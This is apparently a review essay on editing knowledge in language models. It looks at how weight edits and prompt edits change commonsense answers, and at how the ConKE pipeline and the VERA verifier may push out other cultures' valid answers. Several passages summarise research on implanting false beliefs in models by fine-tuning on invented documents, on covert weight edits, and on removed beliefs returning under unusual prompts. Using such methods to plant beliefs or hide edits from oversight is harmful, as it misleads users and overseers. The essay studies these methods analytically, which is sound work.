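*Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which works through the prompt. If the new fact is that brides in Vietnam usually wear red, the worked examples in the prompt might include both questions that this fact should affect and questions that it shouldn't. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works on how to choose the examples so that the edit changes answers to related questions but not to unrelated ones.

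### From facts to commonsense

ROME and MEMIT locate a fact at the end of the subject's name. This suits facts about a named thing such as the Space Needle, but whether "Soil absorbs oil" is plausible depends on all three words. Gupta and colleagues (2023) therefore tried tracing and editing at the subject, the verb and the object in their true-or-false experiments.

Before GPT-2 XL was trained to judge commonsense statements, it was about as accurate as random guessing, and causal tracing showed no clear pattern. After training, its accuracy on one set of statements, PEP3k, rose to 77%, and tracing pointed to the early MLP layers. Those layers may hold commonsense from the model's pretraining or the newly learned skill of labelling statements.

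Editing probably worked better than fine-tuning on this task. On PEP3k, editing at the verb raised F1 from 76% to 92%, while the best fine-tuning reached 81%. On 20Q, editing at the object raised F1 from 76% to 88%, while the best fine-tuning reached 77%. Editing led by about 11 points on both sets. The 20Q lead is a little generous, because editing at the subject did best in the trial used to choose settings, and it gives a lead of 9 points. The fine-tuning scores are also generous, because the researchers stopped training at whichever round scored best on the test statements.

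It did much worse when Gupta and colleagues tested how far the corrections carried. For each mistake that they tried to fix, they used GPT-3 to write related statements. For "Soil absorbs oil", "Ground takes in oil" is a paraphrase that should change too, "Soil is porous" is a reason that the model should accept, and "Rocks absorb oil" is a neighbour that should keep its old label. These are the results on PEP3k:

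| | Mistakes corrected | Paraphrases right | Reasons accepted | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0% | 34% | 31% | 100% |
| Edit at the verb | 88% | 37% | 31% | 58% |
| Fine-tuning, stopped early | 40% | 40% | 56% | 77% |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 100% | 69% | 62% | 26% |

The verb edit corrected most of the mistakes, but it hardly helped with paraphrases and didn't help with reasons at all. It also changed the model's answers to 42% of the neighbours. The object edit on 20Q did better, getting 48% of paraphrases right and leaving 84% of neighbours unchanged. All of these scores are rough because some of the test statements are poor. For example, GPT-3 offered "Tree was used to hit a ball" as a paraphrase of the false statement that a tree kicks a ball. Even so, the failures on paraphrases suggest that the model learned little beyond the wording it was edited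 on.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, edited whole phrases instead of using the true-or-false format. They built a set of 15,600 examples from ATOMIC, a database of everyday causes and effects. One begins "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to", and its edit target is "live happily ever after". Having children or pleasing both families would also be reasonable continuations.

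Ordinary causal tracing measures the probability of one word, but a phrase has many acceptable wordings. Huang and colleagues kept the clean, corrupted and restored runs but instead had two language models score how close the restored answer was in meaning to the target. To separate commonsense from facts about any one person, they also replaced "PersonX" with several names and kept only the locations in the model that mattered for all of them. Across 2,300 examples, they located commonsense in the early and middle MLP layers and most of the attention layers, whereas facts were concentrated in a few MLP layers.

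They checked this by comparing the hidden states that enter and leave each layer, assuming that a layer contributes more if it changes them more. The check is hard to interpret because in one place the paper treats a similarity near zero as a sign that a layer matters a great deal, and in another as a sign that it matters little.

Their editing method, DEM, uses the same comparison to choose three layers for each edit. It then applies a MEMIT-style update to both the MLP and attention weights. On GPT-J it scored 60% for giving the edit target, against 46% for MEMIT and 57% for PMET, the best earlier method. Its advantage was larger on a separate commonsense test, where it scored 42% against 28% for PMET. Choosing layers for each edit seems to have helped, since the commonsense score fell to 32% without it. But when Huang and colleagues edited only the MLP weights, the score for giving the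 edit target only dropped from 60% to 58.5%. If much of the knowledge were in the attention layers, leaving them out should have lowered the score more.

Both papers are now mostly of historical interest, because today's models are far more capable than GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The work continues in ConKE, by Zhang and colleagues, and in *CaseEdit* (2025), which targets small models.

### New knowledge or only a new answer

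An edited model that gives the new answer when asked may have learned the new fact, or only to produce one word after one name. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They used nine weight-editing methods, including MEMIT, to make 2,000 edits from each of four sets of facts in two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had accepted the edit should say anything but "English".

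On CounterFact, a standard set of false facts, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the edit target 98% of the time for the normal sentence and 69% for the negated one. The other eight methods did about as badly. Even putting "not" in the edit itself made little difference. After an edit saying that a woman's mother tongue is not English, the model still completed the positive sentence with the edit target 82% of the time.

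Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they write that all nine methods collapse on all four sets of facts. On one set, Wiki-Counterfact, the edited Llama models gave the edit target in only 4 to 8% of negated sentences. The comparison also leaves out the unedited model. A model that still treats French as Darrieux's language could sensibly complete "is not" with "English", so some of the apparent failures might have occurred without any edit. They would still count against the edit, because they would mean it had not replaced the old fact.

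The models can probably process the word "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that "not" shifts the hidden states of ordinary models in a consistent direction. Removing that shift restored the answer to the sentence without "not" in up to 49% of cases.

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. On CounterFact, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT judged it true 65% of the time, and Qwen2.5 only 37%, although both gave the edit target more than 90% of the time when completing the sentence. In their commonsense experiments, Gupta and colleagues edited and tested only true-or-false judgements. Edits may carry over just as badly from judgements to completions, so a model that labels a custom as true may not mention it when someone asks for advice.

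The choice of test can change which editing method looks best. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) edited GPT-J with MEMIT and with two methods that put the new facts in the prompt. On CounterFact, MEMIT led 87% to about 80% when the test only checked whether the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one. When the model had to write out its answer, MEMIT trailed 46% to 51%.

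Other studies suggest that the old answer remains in the model after an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses the term "superficial editing" for edits after which a model scores almost perfectly on standard tests but returns to its old answers when the prompt changes in certain ways. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the cause in the weights. They edited three models with ROME and MEMIT, for instance changing Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton. Then they trained a mask, a single pattern of weights to switch off, that would undo as many edits as possible.

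The mask switched off between 4.5 and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. On facts it had not been trained on, it made the models prefer the original answer again in 68 to 82% of cases. A single mask can't contain the answers to thousands of unrelated facts, so the original answers must still have been in the model. Holmov and colleagues think that ROME and MEMIT work by making later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal, which overrides the old fact without erasing it. When they blocked the masked weights during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

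If a minority's answer survives in the weights after an edit but almost never appears, it is no use to the person who asks for it. An old answer that survives is more of a problem when a developer has edited out a dangerous belief, since an unusual prompt might bring it back.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and asked how deeply it adopted 24 false claims. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, then argued with it over several turns. They compared three ways of inserting each claim:

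- A persuasive prompt affected the model's work on related tasks, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged.
- AlphaEdit, a recent method for altering weights, rarely affected related tasks and also failed under pressure.
- Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true often produced a belief that the model used and defended.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which handles short facts, because Slocum and colleagues had to cut their detailed story for each claim into separate sentences. The result also seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that recent models can reason with edited facts in an ordinary chat. Perhaps a model can use an edited fact when a question clearly calls for it, but doesn't apply it when writing code for an oven.

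Even fine-tuning on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Slocum and colleagues didn't test claims about customs, but their results suggest that a developer would struggle to implant in a model the claim that ice is warm, but might easily implant the false but plausible claim that wedding guests everywhere bring cash.

### Who edits models today

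MEMIT requires a copy of the model's weights. Developers have one, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public. The remaining obstacles are small, since Meng and colleagues have published MEMIT's code, and Liu and colleagues made their edits on an H100, a chip that cloud companies rent out by the hour. Someone who uses a closed model through an app or a paid API can't apply MEMIT, or GRACE, which needs access to the hidden states, but they can use IKE, which needs only text.

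A weight edit can leave traces. ROME adds a matrix of an unusually simple form, a single column multiplied by a single row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this to identify the edited layer. But an outsider can look for such traces only if the weights are public.

The research gives little sign that companies edit their products' commonsense this way. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL, which was seven years old by then. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) proposes editing for systems that recommend software services, but only as a research idea. Slocum and colleagues present their tests as something developers would need before deploying edited models, which suggests that they think deployment is mostly still to come.

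Companies openly use fine-tuning and system prompts, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Either can make a model favour one community's idea of what is obvious. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning did so more deeply than a weight edit. A company could also edit weights without telling anyone, so the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that nobody does.

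## Whose judgement decides what gets edited

Before anyone can edit a model's commonsense, someone has to decide which of its answers are wrong and what should replace them. A developer with ten edits to make can do this by hand. Zhang and colleagues wanted to make far more, so in ConKE other models make most of the decisions. The method has five steps:

1. Software gives the model everyday events from a database called AbstractATOMIC and asks it to complete them, for example by adding what the person in the event will want next.
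2. VERA scores each completion from 0 to 1. VERA is a plausibility verifier, a model trained to score how believable a commonsense statement is. ConKE treats a score below 0.5 as an error.
3. For each item that needs an edit, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a more general version and then new examples of it. This produces about 160,000 triples.
4. MEMIT, ROME or GRACE edits the model.
5. VERA scores the edited model's completions of a separate set of events.

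No person has to approve an item before the edit. But people wrote much of the material these models learned from, and those writers' ideas of what is obvious affect the result.

### The people who wrote ATOMIC

AbstractATOMIC is based on an older database, ATOMIC. To build ATOMIC, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) took about 24,000 common phrases from stories, books, Google's counts of word sequences and Wiktionary's list of idioms. They replaced people's names with "PersonX" and "PersonY". Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write what probably happens before and after each event, how the people feel and what PersonX seems to be like. For "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", workers wrote that X needs to put coffee in the filter and that Y will be grateful. This produced 877,000 triples.

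For ATOMIC, up to three workers answered each kind of question about an event, and each could give up to four answers. ATOMIC therefore often has several answers to one question, as Sap and colleagues intended. Other workers reviewed a sample of the answers and accepted 86%.

Some details suggest, but don't prove, that many of ATOMIC's workers were American. According to ATOMIC, a person who calls the police "needs to dial 911", which is wrong in most countries. Sap and colleagues also compare the workers' pay with the US federal minimum wage. Nearly everyone Whiting and Watts recruited through the same website was in the United States. ATOMIC's entry on calling the police also describes the caller as "lawful" and "responsible", which may be less obvious to people who have reason to fear the police.

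*COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020) describes a later check in which 173 workers rated a random sample of ATOMIC's triples and accepted 88.5% as always true or likely. To qualify, workers had to give reasonable answers about six triples the researchers picked. This test screens out careless workers, but it also brings back the circular definition of common sense, because the researchers decided who was sensible enough to judge.

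He, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization*, turned ATOMIC into AbstractATOMIC by making its events more general. "PersonX gets a cold" becomes "PersonX gets [disease]", so the answer "see a doctor" covers flu and chickenpox too. Their categories come mainly from Probase, a collection of 2.7 million concepts gathered from the web. The team labelled tens of thousands of these generalisations as valid or invalid and trained models on the labels. These models helped produce 2.9 million general triples.

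Only the event becomes more general. *CAT* (2023) explains that the answers carry over from ATOMIC unchanged, so a phrase that one Mechanical Turk worker typed about a cold can become commonsense about all diseases. He and colleagues treat such statements as plausible or typically true rather than strictly true, and note that someone who gets an invitation may just as plausibly accept as refuse it.

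### How VERA learned what is plausible

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained their verifier, VERA, on about seven million statements labelled true or false. Around six million came from an extended version of ATOMIC and from GenericsKB, a collection of general statements from websites. The rest came from 19 sets of questions and answers, some taken from school exams. ATOMIC therefore supplies both the events in ConKE and many of the statements VERA was trained to rate as plausible.

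Software wrote most of the false statements. For the two databases, it replaced the subject of a true statement with a random one, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resulting statements may be true. For nine of the question sets, a small language model generated 50 possible answers to each question. The software then labelled the three least probable answers false, as long as the model gave each a probability below 15%. This is reasonable for a question about magnets, but a model may give a custom a low probability only because few people have written about it in English. VERA would then learn to rate the custom as implausible.

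The multiple-choice questions also have exactly one answer marked as correct. Part of VERA's training minimises this quantity for each question:

L = −log( exp(z\*) / Σ exp(z_c) )

Here z\* is VERA's raw score for the marked answer, and the sum runs over the raw scores z_c of all the answers, including the marked one. L falls when the marked answer's score rises or another answer's score falls. Suppose a question about breakfast offers rice and bread, and VERA gives both the same raw score. Then L is log 2, or about 0.69, and training can reduce it only by scoring the marked answer above the other, even though people eat both. This part of the training therefore discourages one-to-many relations, which ATOMIC's workers could record.

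VERA turns a raw score z into its final score s with

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

where T is a constant that Liu and colleagues chose so that the scores would match how often statements are correct. They succeeded well on their benchmarks, with an average mismatch of at most three percentage points. This has an awkward consequence for ConKE. If VERA is as well calibrated on ConKE's material, about 40% of the statements that it scores at 0.4 are correct by the benchmarks' own standards. ConKE treats them all as errors. A lower cutoff, such as 0.1, would spare most of the correct answers but miss more of the real mistakes.

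VERA was a good choice for its time. It beat GPT-4 in Liu and colleagues' 2023 tests, although they may have underestimated GPT-4 because they could see only its final answers. VERA scored 80% on SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations. In a small trial, it detected 74% of 27 commonsense errors that people had caught ChatGPT making.

Liu and colleagues built VERA for statements with an "objective, binary" label. "Wedding guests give cash" has no such label unless it specifies where the wedding is. VERA still scores it, as it does any input outside its intended scope. The researchers didn't train or test VERA on moral questions, and they describe it as a research prototype that isn't designed for real-world decisions.

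### A hypothetical wedding

Suppose the event is "PersonX goes to PersonY's wedding", and the model answers that X first needs to put cash in a decorated envelope, which is ordinary in Japan. If VERA scored this answer at 0.4, ConKE would mark the local custom as an error.

VERA can't supply a better answer. Zhang and colleagues don't say where the replacement comes from, but it seems to be ATOMIC's own answer together with GPT-4o's variations on it. Suppose ATOMIC's answer is "buy a present". GPT-4o generalises the wedding to a celebration and then writes new examples in which X buys a present for a graduation or a housewarming. MEMIT writes all of these into the weights. VERA then scores "buy a present" at 0.9, and the edit counts as a success.

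ATOMIC's workers wrote down what wedding guests do where they live, GPT-4o extended their entries, and VERA compared the envelope with what it had learned about weddings in general. Nobody in this process decided that Japanese wedding customs were wrong, but the format made it more likely that they would be treated that way. Sap and colleagues replaced people with variables and suggested that later versions could do the same for cities, but an event like this one includes no location.

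The edit may even be an improvement. If a user asks about weddings without naming a country, "buy a present" could be the more useful answer for most people. But the edit causes a problem if the model also stops mentioning the envelope of cash to someone going to a wedding in Osaka.

### What ConKE improved

Zhang and colleagues edited four models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, ChatGLM2 6B and GPT-J. On new events, VERA rated a larger share of the models' answers as plausible after editing than before. MEMIT and GRACE gave the best results. Using GPT-4o's generalisations also raised the average VERA scores of models edited with MEMIT.

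The same verifier, VERA, selects the errors and grades the repairs. This can work, as when a doctor uses one thermometer to find a fever and to check that it has gone. But if the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the doctor will find fevers in healthy people and then credit the treatment for lowering them. Similarly, if VERA underrates a custom, replacing it with something more familiar raises the score, whether or not the new answer is better. The new events show that the edits carried over to other cases, but only by VERA's standard. Zhang and colleagues also had two people rate some of the answers, but only ones VERA had passed, so the raters couldn't notice good answers it had rejected.

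The best edited model also improved on five commonsense benchmarks that don't use VERA for scoring. The gains were largest on aNLI, where a model chooses the better explanation of events in a short story, and on SocialIQA. This is better evidence, but it is not fully independent, because VERA was trained on the training questions of four of the five benchmarks and so had already learned what their writers considered right. SocialIQA is also close to ATOMIC. *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020), an early proposal to record how commonsense differs between cultures, notes that knowledge from ATOMIC had already raised SocialIQA scores.

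The exception is aNLI, which VERA's training didn't include and on which the edited model still did noticeably better. So ConKE probably improves commonsense reasoning as these benchmarks measure it, but they don't measure whether the model has lost an answer that is right somewhere else.

### Stereotypes in the training data

People who write down commonsense sometimes include their prejudices. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) checked about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB about nationalities, religions, genders and professions. One calls lawyers a "registered menace to society", and another describes Chinese people as very reclusive. Two automatic classifiers, one for sentiment and one for how favourably a sentence presents a group, marked 36.5% and 38.6% of the sentences, respectively, as positive or negative instead of neutral. In ConceptNet, another widely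 used commonsense database, the figures were only 4.5% and 3.4%.

These figures are high for GenericsKB, but they probably exaggerate the amount of prejudice. Mehrabi and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to label some of the sentences, and the workers agreed with only a third of the second classifier's prejudice labels. A positive sentence, such as one saying that nurses help patients, is also not necessarily a stereotype.

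Still, GenericsKB is one of VERA's two largest sources, and VERA's training method could make GenericsKB's stereotypes worse. Suppose the training data labels the sentence about lawyers as true. The software would make false versions by replacing "lawyers" with other subjects, perhaps bakers or pianists. VERA would then learn that being a menace to society is true of lawyers in particular.

Filtering out stereotypes can make a model's output worse. Mehrabi and colleagues removed the positive and negative statements from ConceptNet and retrained a model that generates commonsense statements from it. The new model was less biased, but people rated its statements as lower in quality. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) found a similar trade-off in Japanese. As the model Swallow 70B became less likely to give biased answers, it also became less likely to give correct answers about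 Japanese culture, but not about general commonsense.

The examples in that study's instructions to annotators help to explain why. In one, one of two friends, a man and a woman, has taken parental leave, and the annotator judges whether it is biased to conclude that the woman took it. In the other, Sato tells Suzuki "I have been waiting for you" in humble Japanese, and the annotator judges whether Japanese commonsense supports the conclusion that Suzuki has the higher status. Both conclusions use a social pattern to guess something about a person, so a filter that suppresses the first kind of guess can easily suppress the second.

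Newer collections may contain fewer stereotypes. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) extracted cultural commonsense from language models and had people check the statements about weddings and death. The raters found no stereotypes or excessive generalisations in the statements about China, in either English or Chinese. For Japan, they found them in 8% of the English statements and 20% of the Japanese ones, so using the local language doesn't guarantee a fairer description. These numbers aren't comparable with those for GenericsKB, because they cover only two topics and come from human raters instead of classifiers.

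### Why not ask people?

Zhang and colleagues are right that people can't label commonsense on this scale, which is why they use a verifier. AbstractATOMIC has 2.9 million triples. If a rater needs one minute for each and earns $12 an hour, one rating of every triple costs about $580,000. Five raters from each of twenty countries would cost about $58 million. Even then, much commonsense would be missing, since He and colleagues found that ATOMIC's events directly mention only 0.34% of the more common concepts in Probase.

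People might not be fairer, either. People wrote the sentence about lawyers, and people in one country can agree and still be wrong about another country. A verifier at least applies the same standard to every statement, and researchers can inspect and correct that standard.

A developer could also replace VERA with a newer model with more world knowledge. This would probably help with documented customs, but some evidence suggests that stronger judges have trouble too. *Jury Duty* (2026) gave culturally ambiguous questions to AI judges that can interpret images and compared their judgements with those of five American and five mainland Chinese annotators. It reports failures of both calibration and cultural orientation.

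The argument from scale supports using a verifier to search for possible errors. It gives much less support to letting the verifier make the final decision, because a developer can find out whether the edits are slanted by checking a random sample. At the same rates, the hundred raters could check 1,000 of ConKE's 160,000 triples for about $20,000, so cost is a poor reason to skip this check before an edited model goes into a hospital.

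### When an edit privileges a view

Zhang and colleagues don't say how to tell when an edit favours certain views over others. Every edit favours its target in some sense, so "favours" needs a testable definition. An edit favours one view over others if informed members of another community would reject the edit target for their own setting, and the edited model no longer gives their answer for that setting.

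ATOMIC includes the claim that a person who calls the police needs to dial 911. Researchers could ask people in Britain whether this is true where they live. They would say no, because the emergency number there is 999. The researchers would then ask the model, before and after the edit, which number to dial in London. The edit privileges an American view if the model's answer changes from 999 to 911.

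Comparing the answers before and after the edit matters because a model that never knew the London number has a gap that the edit didn't cause. "Informed" people know both their local customs and the relevant evidence, so someone who believes that sleep cures snakebite can't veto an edit about venom just because the belief is common where they live.

The community also has to be the right size. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked people in different regions of India about everyday cultural practices, and all the regions agreed on only 39.4% of the questions, so five people from Delhi can't speak for the whole country. Choosing annotators who know two cultures well also has a drawback. *Jury Duty* notes that all ten of its annotators did, which probably made the American and Chinese answers more alike.

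Under this narrow definition, a model that gives 911 as the emergency number whenever nobody mentions a place still passes the test if it gives 999 for London. But a frightened person in London may not think to say where they are, so a developer who can tell where a user is should include that information in the test.

By this definition, ConKE may or may not privilege American views. Given ATOMIC's origins, people elsewhere would probably reject some of the edit targets. But Zhang and colleagues don't report asking them about the targets, or testing whether the edited models still give the other community's answer when a question names the place.

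## How one edited answer can displace other valid answers

The probabilities a language model gives to all possible next words add up to 1, so an edit can make one answer more likely only by making others less likely. Developers want this when a new president takes office and the old answer becomes wrong, but if a question has several correct answers, an edit that favors one makes the model less likely to give the rest.

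### What the other answers lose

Suppose a model assigns the invented probabilities below to completions of "People eat with", and a developer then edits the model until "a fork" has a probability of 0.95.

| Answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| a fork | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| chopsticks | 0.30 | 0.025 |
| their hands | 0.20 | 0.017 |
| a spoon | 0.10 | 0.008 |

The combined probability of the last three answers has fallen from 0.60 to 0.05. If they keep their relative sizes, each falls to a twelfth of its previous value. In 1,000 conversations, the model would mention chopsticks about 25 times instead of 300.

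The developer could have stopped raising the fork's probability at 0.45, which would already put it well ahead. But MEMIT and similar methods search for a hidden state that minimises −log P, where P is the probability of the edit target. Raising P from 0.45 to 0.95 lowers −log P from 0.80 to 0.05, and −log P includes no reward for keeping some probability on chopsticks.

The arithmetic guarantees a loss of probability only for this one prompt. "In Japan, people eat with" has its own probabilities, which the edit may or may not change. When a chatbot lists several answers or says that it depends on the country, one answer doesn't have to displace another. Experiments are needed to show how far the loss extends beyond the edited sentence.

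In true-or-false editing, which Gupta and colleagues used, raising the probability of one answer doesn't have to lower that of another. The model judges each statement separately, so "People eat with forks" and "People eat with chopsticks" can both have a 0.95 probability of being true. But if the person who writes the labels has never seen anyone eat rice by hand and marks "People eat with their hands" as false, the edited model will reject it for everyone, including the many people who do. In practice, editing one statement can also change how the model judges others, as happened with neighbouring statements in Gupta and colleagues' work.

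### Testing whether the old answers survive

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called preservation, which checks that when an edit adds an answer to a question with several right answers, the others remain. In the paper's example, after an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should still identify Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister.

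The RippleEdits benchmark tests preservation, meaning whether a model keeps other valid answers after an edit, with questions of the form "The award received by X which is not Y is", where Y is the new answer. The results include only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. When GPT-2 XL was edited with MEMIT, preservation was 100% for recently added facts and facts about popular subjects, but 20% for random facts. With GPT-3, putting the new fact in the prompt instead of changing any weights gave 100% for all three groups.

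The swing from 100% to 20% and back is probably due more to the test than to MEMIT. RippleEdits has only about one preservation question for every two edits, and GPT-2 XL could answer few of the benchmark's questions about random facts before editing, so the scores may depend on a handful of cases.

The test is also lenient, because the model passes if it names any one of the remaining answers. If an edit adds rice to a model's list of breakfast foods, the model gets full marks for still naming bread, even if it has lost beans, porridge and noodle soup. The test may be too harsh in another way. Liu and colleagues found that edited models often produce the edit target even after the word "not", so a model could fail the preservation test while still giving the old answers to an ordinary question.

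*COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, has separate scores for adding new answers and for retaining existing ones. It contains 11,924 multi-step questions, many of them about relations with more than one right answer. One edit changes the filming locations of the movie *Christine* from Los Angeles alone to Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. The question is where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. Los Angeles was right before the edit and still is, and San Francisco is now right too.

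The table shows how often the edited models still gave the other valid answers, which the edits should have preserved. MeLLo keeps edits in a separate store and retrieves them when needed.

| Model and method | 1 edit | 100 edits | 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 28% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MeLLo | 13% | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 33% | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MeLLo | 45% | 44% | 39% |

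The change in score along each row is better evidence of lost answers than a low score alone, because the questions are hard and a model that still has the old answer can fail by losing track of the steps. Qwen2.5 kept most of its score through 100 MEMIT edits but lost nearly all of it at 3,000, by which point it was also failing to learn the new answers. Cheng and colleagues report that models with this many weight edits often produce incoherent text, so the drop looks like general damage rather than one answer replacing another.

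Llama 3.1 seems to have kept its old answers after the edit, but it gave the newly added answers only 5% of the time, so the old ones may have survived because the edit barely worked. A preservation score therefore means little without a measure of how well the edit worked.

Cheng and colleagues also read individual cases and found more direct evidence of displacement. After a MEMIT edit, small models tended to repeat the new answer to any related question, whether or not it fitted. This repetition even raised their scores for learning new answers. For example, a model edited to give rice as a breakfast food could score well on that measure by answering "rice" to every question about meals.

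### Why a later edit tends to win

One edited answer can displace other valid answers partly because of how MEMIT and ROME find the place to edit. Both use a key that represents the subject. Two answers with the same subject and relation answer the same question, so they share a key and the methods have no way to tell them apart.

*SetKE* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Roman Empire, which lay in both Europe and Asia. Changing "Europe" to "Africa" may turn both answers into "Africa". In tests on GPT-2 XL, the editing methods ROME and MEMIT did worse as the number of valid answers to a question rose. Standard benchmarks seldom reveal this problem because they contain few questions with several valid answers. In CounterFact, only 315 of the 10,000 facts examined shared both a subject and a relation with another fact.

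Their solution is to edit the whole list at once, from {Europe, Asia} to {Africa, Asia}. The software compares the answers the developer wants with the answers the model already gives and finds the pairing that fits best overall. It matches Asia with Asia, so only Europe has to change. After 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, this method scored 96% for giving the intended answers, against 75% for ROME and 61% for MEMIT.

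So the forced choice between answers comes partly from editing them one at a time. But Wei and colleagues tested only GPT-2 models and GPT-J, and the usual measures they used don't check whether an ordinary question would still bring up every answer on the list. Their method also requires someone to write the complete list, which is easy for the continents of the Roman Empire but close to impossible for what people eat for breakfast.

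Edits can interfere with each other even when they change different facts about the same subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) edited several facts about one person, such as a basketball player's team and citizenship. With ROME and MEMIT, the first edit worked much less often when the second was about the same person than when it was about someone else. The keys for two facts about one subject were almost identical. An edit about what wedding guests wear could weaken an earlier one about what they give by the same mechanism, although nobody has tested this with customs.

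The order of edits matters most when different people disagree about the answer. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that lets several users edit a model in plain language. The system turns a user's sentence into a triple, then checks a database for an earlier triple with the same subject and relation but a different object. If it finds one, it undoes the earlier edit, deletes the old triple and writes the new one.

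Replacing an old answer with a new one makes sense for a question like who is president, but a question about wedding customs can have several valid answers. Suppose a user in Osaka tells OneEdit that wedding guests bring cash, and a user in Toronto then tells it that they bring a present. OneEdit would treat the second statement as a correction and delete the first. Its developers designed it for facts and say that it doesn't support commonsense.

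Without a system like this, successive edits to the same fact can do more damage. The researchers had two or three users change one fact in turn and measured locality:

| Method, on GPT-J | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98% | 4% | 1% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 42% | 33% |
| OneEdit with MEMIT | 95% | 99% | 98% |

On a newer model, Qwen2 7B, ROME still fell to 48% with three users, but MEMIT stayed above 99%, so the damage isn't inevitable. Undoing the old edit before making a new one helps protect everything else the model knows, but the first user still loses their answer because the system deliberately removes it.

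Plain MEMIT has much the same effect on the first user's answer. In the apple example, an edit moved the layer's output for apples from red to (0.2, 0.8), where the first number stands for red and the second for green. If another user edits it back to red with the same settings, the output becomes (0.84, 0.16). Neither user asked to remove the other colour, but each edit removes most of it because MEMIT works by reducing the difference between the layer's output and the new answer.

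### Spread to connected facts

An edit can also change a model's answers to questions it wasn't meant to affect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured how far such errors spread. They built a network of 432,562 facts, linking two facts if they share a person, place or thing. Then they trained models to accept a false claim, for instance that the capital of France is Lyon, and asked about other facts between one and five links away. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the training.

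Across four recent models with 2 to 31 billion weights, about 36% of these answers became wrong, ranging from 21% for Gemma 4 31B to 52% for Qwen3.5 9B. Confusion between similar names explained little of this. Pairs with names as close as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, the Beatles' company, made up less than 1% of the total.

In all four models, facts were more likely to go wrong if their answer, such as "the United States", was also the answer to many other facts. The researchers had reason to expect obscure facts to suffer most, since those are harder for models to learn. If the same is true of customs, a careless edit about a local custom could damage the majority's answers as well as those of minorities, who are the usual concern.

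These results have two large limitations. First, the researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, rather than ROME or MEMIT. In one set of runs on Qwen3.5 9B, 94% of answers went wrong at one link and 75% still did at five. Because the damage fades so slowly, it may be partly a general decline, although the researchers mixed several hundred unrelated questions into the training to prevent one. Second, they left out relations with several valid answers, such as a person's children, because they couldn't have told a wrong answer from a different right one. The study is good evidence that updates spread, but it can't show whether one valid answer displaces another.

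They also tested a remedy: training the model to keep its original behaviour on a small set of popular facts during the update. In the runs on Qwen3.5 9B, this cut the average share of spoiled answers from 80% to 68%. They acknowledge that protecting popular facts first may leave less-known ones with less protection. For customs, that could mean protecting the answers that are already the safest.

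### Spread across languages

Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Boundaries*, edited models in English and then asked about the edited facts in other languages. They used about 550 edits from each of two standard datasets and translated them with Google Translate. For Mistral 7B with ROME on CounterFact, the new answer appeared in 50% of cases in German, 57% in Spanish, 47% in Italian and 49% in French. When they made the edit in the same language as the question, the new answer appeared in 81 to 86% of cases.

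In models built for Tamil and Kannada, English edits carried over to those languages at most 1% of the time. The result for Hindi was strange, at 56% with ROME but 2% with MEMIT. Part of the problem is that these models are hard to edit at all. Even when the edit was in Tamil, ROME worked only 12% of the time and MEMIT 48%.

Banerjee and colleagues treat poor transfer between languages as a failure, which it is for the facts they edit. If the British prime minister changes, the model should give the new name in Tamil too. But if someone edits the model in English to say that wedding guests bring a boxed present, Tamil speakers may be better off if the edit doesn't transfer, because the method's weakness would accidentally preserve the local answer.

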